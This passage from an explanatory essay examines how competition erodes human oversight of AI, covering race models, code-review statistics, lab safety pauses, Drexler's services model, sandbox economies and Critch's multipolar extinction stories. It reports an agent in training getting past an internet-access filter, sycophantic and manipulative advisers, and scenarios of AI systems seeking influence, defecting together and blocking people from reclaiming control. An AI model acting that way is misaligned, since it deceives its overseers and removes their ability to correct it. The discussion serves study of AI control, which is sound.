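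Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round, ignoring the smaller benefits, and an unsafe player has a 60% chance of losing everything. Two safe players earn 50 each. An unsafe player earns 60 against a safe one, who gets nothing, and two unsafe players earn 30 each. This is the two-firm dilemma again. If the chance of losing everything rises to 70%, an unsafe player earns only 45 against a safe one, so no one gains by cutting corners while everyone else is safe. But a safe player still gets nothing against an unsafe one, whereas two unsafe players earn 22.5 each. Once unsafe behaviour is common, a company that returns to safety alone is worse off, even though no company would have gained by being the first to cut corners.

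Rules that enforce safety help in the dilemma zone, where the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above that range they are unnecessary, because safe behaviour spreads anyway. Below it they lower the players' average payoff. At a 20% risk, for example, two unsafe players earn 60 each and two safe ones earn 50. With more than two teams in each race, the dilemma zone grows, and there is no longer any level of risk at which safe behaviour spreads without rules.

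When the prize is distant, the benefits of each round matter more, and monitoring can leave players worse off. In one example from the paper (c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5), unsafe players face a 20% risk of losing everything, and two safe players earn about 1 each per round. If inspectors catch unsafe players half the time, safe behaviour spreads, even though two unsafe players would earn more, at 1.2 each. Without inspectors, unsafe behaviour spreads and players earn 1.6 each. Han and his co-authors conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

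That advice depends on the paper's measure of social welfare, which is the players' average payoff and leaves out the public. If each unsafe player also did 0.7 units of harm to outsiders per round, the unsafe population would produce a net 0.9 per player, less than the safe one. The zone where regulation helps would then be larger than in the paper.

In an article for The Conversation, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) argued that a single rule for all AI races would work badly, and that the races likely to end soonest need regulation most. To apply this advice, a regulator would have to estimate how much faster companies move by cutting corners and how likely an accident is. The 2019 paper used a model partly because there was so little data about the race.

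### Did competition make AI less transparent?

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep learning replaced programs like Deep Blue, whose rules people could read, with networks whose decisions are hard to explain. He writes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AI systems but now talk about "steering" them. He says people gave up this control voluntarily because they were competing to build the most impressive models.

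People lost the ability to inspect how these systems reach their decisions, but it is much less clear that competition was the cause. Hendrycks himself says deep learning was more versatile and performed better. AlphaZero could learn several games, while Deep Blue could play only chess. He also says a traditional rule-based program could hardly have written a speech in the style of Barack Obama, as a language model can. Even a laboratory without rivals would have had good reason to switch to deep learning if it wanted a program that could do these things.

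Competition may have made the switch to neural networks faster, or discouraged people from spending longer on transparent methods. Showing this would require comparing research groups under strong and weak competitive pressure, which Hendrycks doesn't do. The example also concerns the loss of readable programs, which is different from the loss of human checks. A company can still pay people to check a neural network's output, or choose not to check a readable program's.

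### What happened to code review

Software companies keep detailed records of who checks what, so they provide much better evidence. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on or approve before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

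Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The table shows how review changed over the study.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

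This is a measured loss of oversight, at least as a share of the work. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. By these figures, people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. The number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, because both the total and the unreviewed share increased.

The extra human reviews were mostly quick approvals. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Review became less thorough across the company's work as a whole, not just for code written by AI. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received slightly more comments.

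He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This could mean the company had been reviewing more than it needed to, or that automated reviewers had become good enough. But the study did not measure security faults, major incidents or how hard the code would be to maintain. A manager who saw these results might reasonably cut human review further, as in the second step of the mechanism.

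The study is weaker evidence about competition. The pressure came from the company's own target, and the study has no data on whether the company gained customers or whether rivals copied it. The company was also unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, so other companies may have changed less.

Open-source projects show a similar change. Bodkin and his co-authors examined pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. In mid-2026, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024, but they wrote less than half as many comments per 1,000 lines of code. For pull requests that used AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of the early-2024 level. For accounts that submit large numbers of pull requests automatically, the share reviewed fell below 30%.

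Regular contributors meanwhile increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. The total number of comments may therefore have stayed about the same while the amount of code nearly tripled, although the two measures do not cover exactly the same pull requests. The comment rate is also only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read code closely and have no comments.

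The evidence from inside the leading AI companies is mostly testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Both companies publish figures on how much work their AI systems do and how often people intervene, but neither reports how well its staff understand the results. AI can do a larger share of the work without any loss of oversight if people still understand and check the important parts.

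### Weaker promises and real pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

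This is the clearest case of competition weakening a promise, because the new condition refers to competitors. It resembles the race in which every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Under the old pledge, Anthropic risked becoming like the firm that keeps reviewing and earns 70 while its rival earns 120.

However, weakening the promise did not by itself reduce oversight, because it did not remove a reviewer or cancel a test. In August, Anthropic acted more cautiously than the February policy might suggest. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Judging whether its oversight had weakened overall would require knowing how much of its work people checked before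 and after the policy changed.

That summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training got past a filter meant to limit its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but by November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

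These pauses count against the strongest form of the erosion argument, which says that competition prevents any company from stopping, because two fierce competitors stopped within weeks of each other. But both had recently had serious accidents that exposed them to public anger and legal trouble. This gave them more to lose by carrying on, much as the penalty does in the two-firm example. Because the accidents happened at about the same time, neither company had to stop while its main rival went ahead. A company with a clean record would have less reason to pause, even if its oversight were just as weak.

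In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require this. Bodkin and his co-authors see these promises as a sign that laboratories also face competitive pressure to become safer.

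Another reading is that the companies feel trapped. In the two-firm example, each firm would welcome a penalty that applied to both, because it would then earn 100 instead of 90. So a company under strong pressure to cut corners might still ask for regulation. It could also ask out of real concern about the technology, or in the hope that rules would burden smaller rivals more, and the request alone is not enough to tell which.

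### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich pointed to aviation and nuclear power as industries where markets rewarded safety. These industries also test the people in charge. In the United States, pilots must meet Federal Aviation Administration certification standards, and nuclear operators must pass licensing exams. An airline cannot undercut its rivals by hiring cheaper, uncertified pilots, because every airline must follow the same rule.

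These industries show that oversight can survive competition, though it might not have survived without the rules. The comparison with AI is imperfect, as Bodkin and his co-authors acknowledge, because engineers understand the principles behind aircraft and reactors much better than anyone understands a large neural network. A crash is also hard to hide, whereas a company may never learn that its losses began with a piece of code that nobody had read.

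Bodkin and his co-authors mention AI laws in New York and Illinois among the reasons laboratories are adopting more formal processes. An audit law such as Illinois's could work like the penalty in the two-firm example if it covers all the main competitors and if auditors can detect missing oversight. A signature on a pull request is poor evidence of oversight, since so many reviewers approve without comment.

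They propose to test understanding directly. In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts would choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI to work out their answers. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on that work until it had fixed the problem. If a quarter of a company's work would fail, 17 audits chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits.

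No laboratory has yet tried such an audit. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for money or access might hesitate to fail it, and laboratories could press for easier questions as competition increased. Bodkin and his co-authors think the best protection would be to require audits of all competing laboratories and bar them from choosing their own auditors.

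## AI as a collection of services

In the two-firm example, a company can save money by cutting human review, and its AI agent will keep working. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a way of building advanced AI in which human choices would be part of what the customer pays for. Drexler thought that research on AI risk had concentrated too much on single agents that pursue their own goals in the world and rewrite themselves to become more capable.

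Eric Drexler's alternative to the single-agent view, set out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this model, AI systems are products of research and development, like other software. Each one performs a bounded task, using limited resources to produce a limited result in a limited time. The collection as a whole has general ability because some services can develop new ones when a customer needs something that no existing service can do. Rohin Shah, summarizing the report, described its core idea as looking at the path by which people will develop general intelligence, instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will turn up at some point.

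Drexler's favourite example is a superhuman translation system, which might need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry but would still only turn one text into another and stop. He argues that training it harder would not give it wider goals, such as world domination, because optimising for quality and efficiency removes any computation that does not help with translating.

Drexler's answer to the instrumental convergence thesis is that a very intelligent system can have a limited goal, such as finishing a page of text. This follows if, as Bostrom holds, any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Gathering energy or resisting shutdown would only slow such a system down. Drexler does expect the organisations that use AI services to seek money and power, as organisations already do.

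### Faster progress without a self-improving agent

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers pictured this as one system improving itself. Drexler thinks the explosion doesn't require such a system. He expects AI to gradually automate and speed up human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Researchers in 2019 already used programs to search for better network layouts and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

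Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to develop one generation of research tools, and each generation lets it work 20% faster on the next. The tenth generation would take about 2.3 months, even though no tool in this example modifies itself or has goals. If three of the original 12 months consist of human decisions that nobody can speed up, the tenth generation would take about 4.7 months, and no later generation could take less than three months.

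Drexler thought basic research would need little human checking, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody uses it. He therefore did not expect human decisions to slow research much. He thought applications would need much more checking, but he saw human guidance there as part of the work, since a service is only good if it does what people want.

He treats agents as one kind of product that the development services can make. A laboratory able to build a self-improving agent would already have tools good enough to automate much of its research, and could use them to build whatever else its customers needed. Packaging those tools into one agent would be extra work for little return. He still expects somebody to build such an agent unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to. He hopes that by then the world will have very capable services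 for detecting and containing it.

### Designing a drug

Critics of the services model often ask how it would handle a task as broad as curing cancer. Drexler quotes an earlier warning that a superintelligent system given that task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that nobody would develop medicine as a single task. The table shows how a company might use separate services to design a drug for a kidney disease. The details are invented, but the division of work follows his account.

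| Step | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Read published research and list ten proteins that may drive the disease | Which protein to target |
| Design | Generate a million molecules that might act on it | Which side effects would rule a molecule out |
| Prediction | Estimate how well each molecule works and how toxic it is, while a rival service looks for mistakes | Which 20 molecules to make |
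| Testing | Plan experiments and analyse the results | Whether to begin trials in people, and whether to take part in one |
| Approval | Summarise the evidence and point out gaps | Whether doctors may prescribe the drug |

None of these services needs a theory of human welfare, because patients, ethics committees and regulators supply the judgments, many of which the law already requires. The prediction service cannot order a trial, and if it has a fault, developers can test and replace it without changing the other services.

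People might still approve whatever the services recommend, so Drexler also considers how to train an adviser. Suppose a drug programme would produce 10 units of benefit, and honest advice gives it a 50% chance of approval, while an exaggerated summary gives it a 90% chance. If the developer rewards the adviser for the benefit that actually results, its average reward is 5 for honest advice and 9 for exaggeration. If the developer instead rewards it for the benefit its plan would bring once approved, the reward is 10 either way, which removes one reason to manipulate people. Drexler concedes that vendors who compete for customers may still sell the advice that people most like to hear. OpenAI did much the same with its sycophantic update.

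He also doubts that competition would force people to give up the biggest decisions. A missile defence system or a trading program has to react faster than a person can, but people have more time to choose a strategy, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer them a list of excellent options. Starting a drug trial is a decision of this kind, unlike a decision about one line of code among thousands. His argument therefore fits senior managers better than the reviewers who approve code without comment.

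### What the services model shows and hides

People who think of AI as a finished agent look for safety mainly in its goals, whereas Drexler draws attention to everything a developer controls before release. The developer can limit what information a service receives, how large its model is and what it remembers between tasks, all without understanding the model's inner workings. The developer can also freeze a tested version, so that customers use the version that passed. Unlike people, an AI service need not keep learning as it works. For example, a company can collect experience from thousands of self-driving cars, train a new version centrally and test it before any car receives it.

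The model also gives more weight to ordinary misuse. A criminal could use a harmless design service to make a weapon, and a company could use a persuasion service to make a game more addictive. In both cases the service does what its operator intends, so better intent alignment would not help. Drexler thought that automated research might bring such harms sooner than people expected, even without a rogue system.

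Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex, connects AI services with Paul Christiano's worry that AI will probably be better at pursuing measurable targets, such as clicks or profit, than vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. A collection of well-behaved services could then strengthen whichever parts of society have measurable aims.

Calling each part a service can hide what the parts do together. A company could connect forecasting, planning and trading services in a loop to make money. Each service would stop when it finished its task, but the loop would keep running and might acquire resources much as Bostrom's agent would. Drexler names money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem and says that combinations of services could behave like agents without anyone intending it. He admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services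 and unsafe agents. That makes the model hard to apply as a safety rule, because a developer may turn a safe service into an unsafe agent by adding memory, a longer task or one more connection.

### Would a unified agent win?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. But he thought that later, very powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, and weaker services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

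Ngo argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. In the drug example, a researcher running toxicity tests might notice something that casts doubt on the original theory of the disease. A single mind can connect the two immediately, but separate services can do so only if a designer has provided a way to pass that observation back. He pointed out that machine-learning systems trained on a whole task were already beating systems that people had divided into parts, because people do not know the best way to divide them. Different services may also need the same basic abilities, which would be cheaper to build once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly.

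Drexler's main reply is that a unified agent would not avoid any of this work. It would have to contain something equivalent to every service, plus a way of coordinating them, so combining them only makes the complexity harder to see. That is a good reply to the claim that a general agent would be simpler, but it does not address Ngo's claim about performance, because training might find a better arrangement within a single agent than engineers could design using separate services.

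Ngo also thought a collection of services would tend to become an agent. Something has to choose and combine the services for each new job, and that coordinator would need broad knowledge and long-term plans. Companies would also have reasons to remove people. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, the company could dismiss the executive and tell the system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. They still disagree about how often companies would do it.

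Alexander was more sympathetic. He compared services to the car, the crane and the gun, which each outperform the human body at one thing and don't need to be combined. But he was unsure how services would handle problems with few past examples, such as defending against a nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense from many fields. Drexler thought a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train, since letting AIs practise in simulated worlds resembles the process that gave humans their drives.

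Alexander's last doubt was about learning. People become better thinkers by choosing which books to read and whom to ask, and an AI that chose its own experiments might similarly overtake one that only answered questions. Several readers referred him to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that AI tools are likely to turn into agents. If Branwen is right, the market would select for agency even if no buyer asked for it, because agents would do better work.

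Ngo added, with less confidence, that technical researchers should concentrate on agents even if services come first. Cutting a 50% risk from agents by a tenth would remove 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk from services by nine-tenths would remove 4.5. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows how large either risk is. If the services risk were 10%, the same nine-tenths cut would remove 9 points, and the conclusion would reverse.

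### Drexler's second look

Drexler returned to his 2019 report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its abstract model had held up well, although language models had developed in ways he had not foreseen. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to each role with prompts and further training. The main criticism in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is that the report neglected foundation models, which companies train once on broad data and then adapt, and gave readers the impression that companies would train a separate model from scratch for every task.

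He conceded that this weakened his argument that general agents would be too complicated to be worth building, though he did not think it settled the matter. Language models could also play a power-seeking character if someone prompted them to, whatever a theory of rational agents might predict. He now thought general agents would be easier to build than he had supposed and would probably be built. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised set of focused ones. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible or malicious people.

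He also noted that people run more copies of models as they become more capable, and he thought this Darwinian pressure could push models towards agent-like behaviour over many generations, which may pass quickly in AI. This brings his position closer to Branwen's, since agents could spread even if designers intended every product to be a bounded service.

### The model in 2026

In Ngo's summary, Drexler expected little demand for unified AIs that carry out large, general tasks on their own. That forecast has failed, because companies now sell general models as agents that can work for hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of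 at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Other parts of Drexler's model have been more accurate. Developers still release these agents in tested versions, and customers mostly use them for particular jobs. AI research has also sped up roughly as Drexler described, with many copies of an AI model doing pieces of the work while people choose the direction. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published result from the original code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum 15 months later.

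Both sides can claim some of this evidence, because "service" is a loose term. Drexler's model always included agents that perform bounded tasks for a client, so a general agent that someone uses for an afternoon arguably fits it. Ngo complained in 2019 that the model's idea of a service was fuzzy, like the idea of general intelligence it replaced. A clearer test is whether any AI system improves itself without people setting the goals or approving the results.

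Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put the share higher. Both figures measure who typed the code and are weak evidence of who had the idea or judged whether it worked.

The Next Web reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, which called this an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the benefit of speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Drexler had hoped that human oversight would not hold back basic research. At Anthropic it apparently does, which gives the company a reason to review less, as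 Ngo predicted.

Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress might stall, which the company considers unlikely. AI might continue to make research more efficient while people direct it, letting a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over the whole process of improving itself. Anthropic says it is on the second path, which is close to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) with general agents doing the work.

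### Patchwork AGI

Drexler assumed that someone would develop and test each service. Tomašev and colleagues, writing in December 2025, were more concerned with what might happen when agents from many developers hire each other. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it.

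Proponents of the patchwork view cite Drexler's services model as a forerunner, and both views place general ability in the collection as a whole. But Drexler's services need not be agents and their developers combine them deliberately, whereas patchwork agents belong to different owners and their collective ability could arise without a plan. The group might have something like goals of its own, as a corporation can pursue an aim that no employee holds. It could also hire people for physical or specialist work while still making the decisions itself.

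The case for AI developing as a collection of services is largely economic. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists. Shared technical standards then let agents find each other and exchange work. If connecting agents is difficult, the network will have few connections and general ability will come late. If it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it.

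The change could also be sudden. Someone might release a coordinating program that divides up tasks better, and the network could then solve problems it couldn't solve the day before. Retesting each agent on its own would not reveal the change, so Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watch for clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information and stay together.

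The hypothesis depends on single agents remaining good at some tasks and poor at others. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours, but METR has since found that Claude Mythos Preview can handle longer ones. If models keep improving this quickly, a single model may become general before any network does. Tomašev and colleagues reply that markets of agents will need rules either way, since general agents would also trade with each other.

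### Sandbox economies

The proposed rules would apply inside a *sandbox economy*, a market for AI agents, which operators would keep separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Information and money could cross its boundary only through channels that people monitor. The plan has four layers of defence: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation.

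Market design is the most original layer. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, so investigators could trace harm to a person or company. An agent would also deposit a bond before risky work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Suppose an agent could gain $1,000 by inventing test data, and overseers catch one such fraud in four. If a caught agent keeps the $1,000 but loses its bond, the bond must exceed $4,000 to make fraud unprofitable on average.

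Other charges would make agents pay for harm they do to others. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, for example, would pay a high fee because it makes other agents' searches slower and less accurate. A tiny tax on each transaction would discourage floods of automated bargaining, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity spiked. Some of the monitors' triggers would have to stay secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

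The layers protect each other only if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss one attack in ten, independently of one another, one attack in 10,000 gets through. If they all rely on similar AI models and share a blind spot that covers 2% of attacks, at least one in 50 gets through. Tomašev and colleagues' claim depends on failures being largely uncorrelated, which could easily be untrue if agents and overseers are built on the same few foundation models.

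They acknowledge several other weak points. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets it do so could also leak. Human checkers could face more transactions than they can read, as code reviewers already do. Whoever runs the central registry could abuse it, and a powerful group of agents might capture it. Many of the measures do not yet exist in working form.

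Competition is another difficulty because bonds, taxes and safety checks would make agents inside the sandbox more expensive than agents outside it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. But companies have little reason to pay when the harm falls on someone else, so they will probably keep their agents on the open internet unless the law requires otherwise.

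## Harm that no single AI system causes

Tracing each AI agent to a legal owner, as in the sandbox economy, would help less if thousands of companies each contributed a little to the harm and rivals would replace any company that stopped. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out this way.

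A *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP) continues regardless of which agents carry out its parts. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people can lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop that friend alone.

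### The production web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.

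The most automated firms also make deals fastest, and they trade more and more with each other. The group comes to get everything it needs from its own firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, and from factories whose robots can build almost anything. One firm develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls the group a *production web*, which can run without any input from outside.

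At first people enjoy cheap, plentiful goods. But human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the payment records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Lawsuits fail because courts look for harm to consumers, who are getting low prices. By the time people agree that the web threatens their survival, its facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

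Critch retells the story with different details, but every version ends in extinction. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. In a much faster version, automated organisations trade in a new digital currency, and within a year their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day.

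According to Critch, competitive pressure to produce drives every version of the story. He compares this pressure to a control loop, which keeps a process on course despite disturbances, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. But Critch chose how each version ends, so the stories illustrate what he means by robustness without showing that real economies have it.

### Taking one firm away

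Suppose ten automated firms each build 100 factories a year, and a government closes one of them. Output falls from 1,000 factories to 900. If each of the other nine can take on about 11 of the closed firm's orders, output soon returns to 1,000. Much the same happens if the firm stays open but its board insists on approving every deal, and its customers leave for faster rivals. This is why Critch thinks aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough.

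Now suppose all ten firms buy their robot controllers from a single supplier. If the government closes that supplier, all ten stop until someone else learns to make the controllers. The government gains little if that takes a month, but it can control the whole industry if that takes ten years. So a process may continue no matter who builds the factories and still depend heavily on who makes one part. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, pointed out in reply to Critch that a few giant companies dominate AI and only a couple of firms lead in chips.

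Critch thinks safety work needs to give each AI system a strong preference against harming people. He thinks it also needs to reduce the pressure to produce, for example through a law that makes all ten firms wait for human approval, or to create ways for firms to cooperate. He also stresses that robust processes can be good. Some organisations that run dangerous technology have very few accidents because their safety routines do not depend on particular members of staff.

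### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano objected that the story works only if the AI systems fail to serve their owners. He argued that a firm run by an aligned AI would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition explains why the firm would produce and invest so much, but not why it would stop using its wealth as its shareholders wished. Aligned AI managers would tell the board what was likely to happen, and if drinking water ran short, they would work as hard to secure it for the owners as they had worked to secure electricity for the factories.

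Critch's wording partly supports this objection. He writes that the firms' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned for productive business, which comes close to saying that nobody has aligned them.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its small mistakes. But the meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all boards to keep the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. The boards face the same dilemma as the two firms that stopped reviewing AI work, and the AI follows its instructions throughout.

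Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because small losses multiply. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of the match between what the board wants and what the firm does, only about 37% would remain. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the losses, but an AI trying to do what its owners wanted would look for its mistakes and correct them.

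Christiano replied that the AI in Critch's account is plainly misaligned. An AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, or that keeps resources after the owners ask for them back, is a central example of what alignment researchers try to prevent.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI that skips the meetings on the board's orders and is honest about the drawbacks is still intent-aligned, unlike one that knowingly destroys the board members' water supply because nobody is checking. Critch gives a believable account of how firms might reach the first situation, but does not explain how they get from there to the second without an alignment failure.

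### Ownership, bargaining and coordination

Whether owners keep their power depends on how much it costs a firm to serve them. Suppose investors on average save 99% of their income, while one owner saves 95% and spends the rest on people's needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by only about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is about 31%. An owner who saved 50% would keep about 1% of the original share, but would still be about 100 times richer than at the start.

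Christiano thinks supporting people would cost very little compared with what such an economy could produce. Critch agrees about the long run, but thinks even a small advantage from neglecting human values could matter early on, when rivals are closely matched. And being 100 times richer helps an owner only if nobody can seize the wealth. Christiano considers war and insecure property more obvious dangers than differences in saving.

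Critch's account of bargaining is weaker. He expects the production-minded parts of rival societies to cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do, because agreeing to produce more is easier than agreeing on how to safeguard human values. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its best methods with a Chinese one for nothing, when a competitor that sold its methods would earn more. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But any two firms would make such a deal, including two that cared about people, so it gives production-minded firms no special advantage.

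Shulman objected that the governments of the United States, its main allies and China are few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to bear its cost. In 2021 the United States and those allies produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were about to die, giving them a stronger motive to act than they have on climate change. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

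An honest warning helps most when leaders can act on it. The managers in the two-firm example could not act on one, because neither could hold the other to an agreement. A government can hold both firms to one, so Shulman's argument is strong within one country. Between countries, the argument depends on whether leaders can check that the other side is keeping its promises.

Critch also described a *flash war*, in which two countries set their detection systems to answer any attack with all-out retaliation, and one system malfunctions. Someone in the discussion proposed a version in which the AI systems sincerely recommend such a policy and their commanders wrongly trust their judgement. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand irreversible decisions to systems so bad at forecasting. The proposed version requires incompetence, but no AI disobeys or deceives anyone, so Christiano's objection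 applies less to it than to the production web.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano (2019) had already described a gradual catastrophe in *What failure looks like*. He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it cannot use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning will widen this gap between easily measured goals and other goals, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

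Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 60% of them. One policy prevents 100 burglaries, so reports fall from 600 to 540. Another prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that victims report only half, so reports fall to 500. An AI system that chooses the policy with the fewest reports will pick the second, although it leaves the city with 100 more burglaries than the first.

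Christiano expects similar failures throughout society. Companies at first seek profit by making useful products, but end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still own shares, but their advisers trick them into thinking their money is changing the world. Lawmakers appear to solve problems while voters become less able to see what the problems are. For a while, people notice these failures and choose better measures. Eventually, correcting the measures also becomes too complicated for people, so they hand that work to systems that again pursue something easy to measure.

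There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people are in fact getting richer. Countries that slow down fall behind. Christiano calls this gradual failure "going out with a whimper". In the second part of his scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well while it benefits them. During a war or a large cyberattack, many of them stop cooperating at once, and people cannot recover.

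This outwardly resembles the production web, but Christiano presents both parts as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. In his scenario, companies that could only build AI that pursues crude measures would be in trouble even if they cooperated perfectly. Critch's scenario instead depends on companies being unable to cooperate, which would cause trouble even if their AI were nearly perfect.

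Christiano also shares Critch's worry that people may be unable to reverse the delegation of work to AI. He told AXRP that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they will have no other way to do it, and the AI systems together will be powerful enough to stop people from taking it back.

### Institutions that need people

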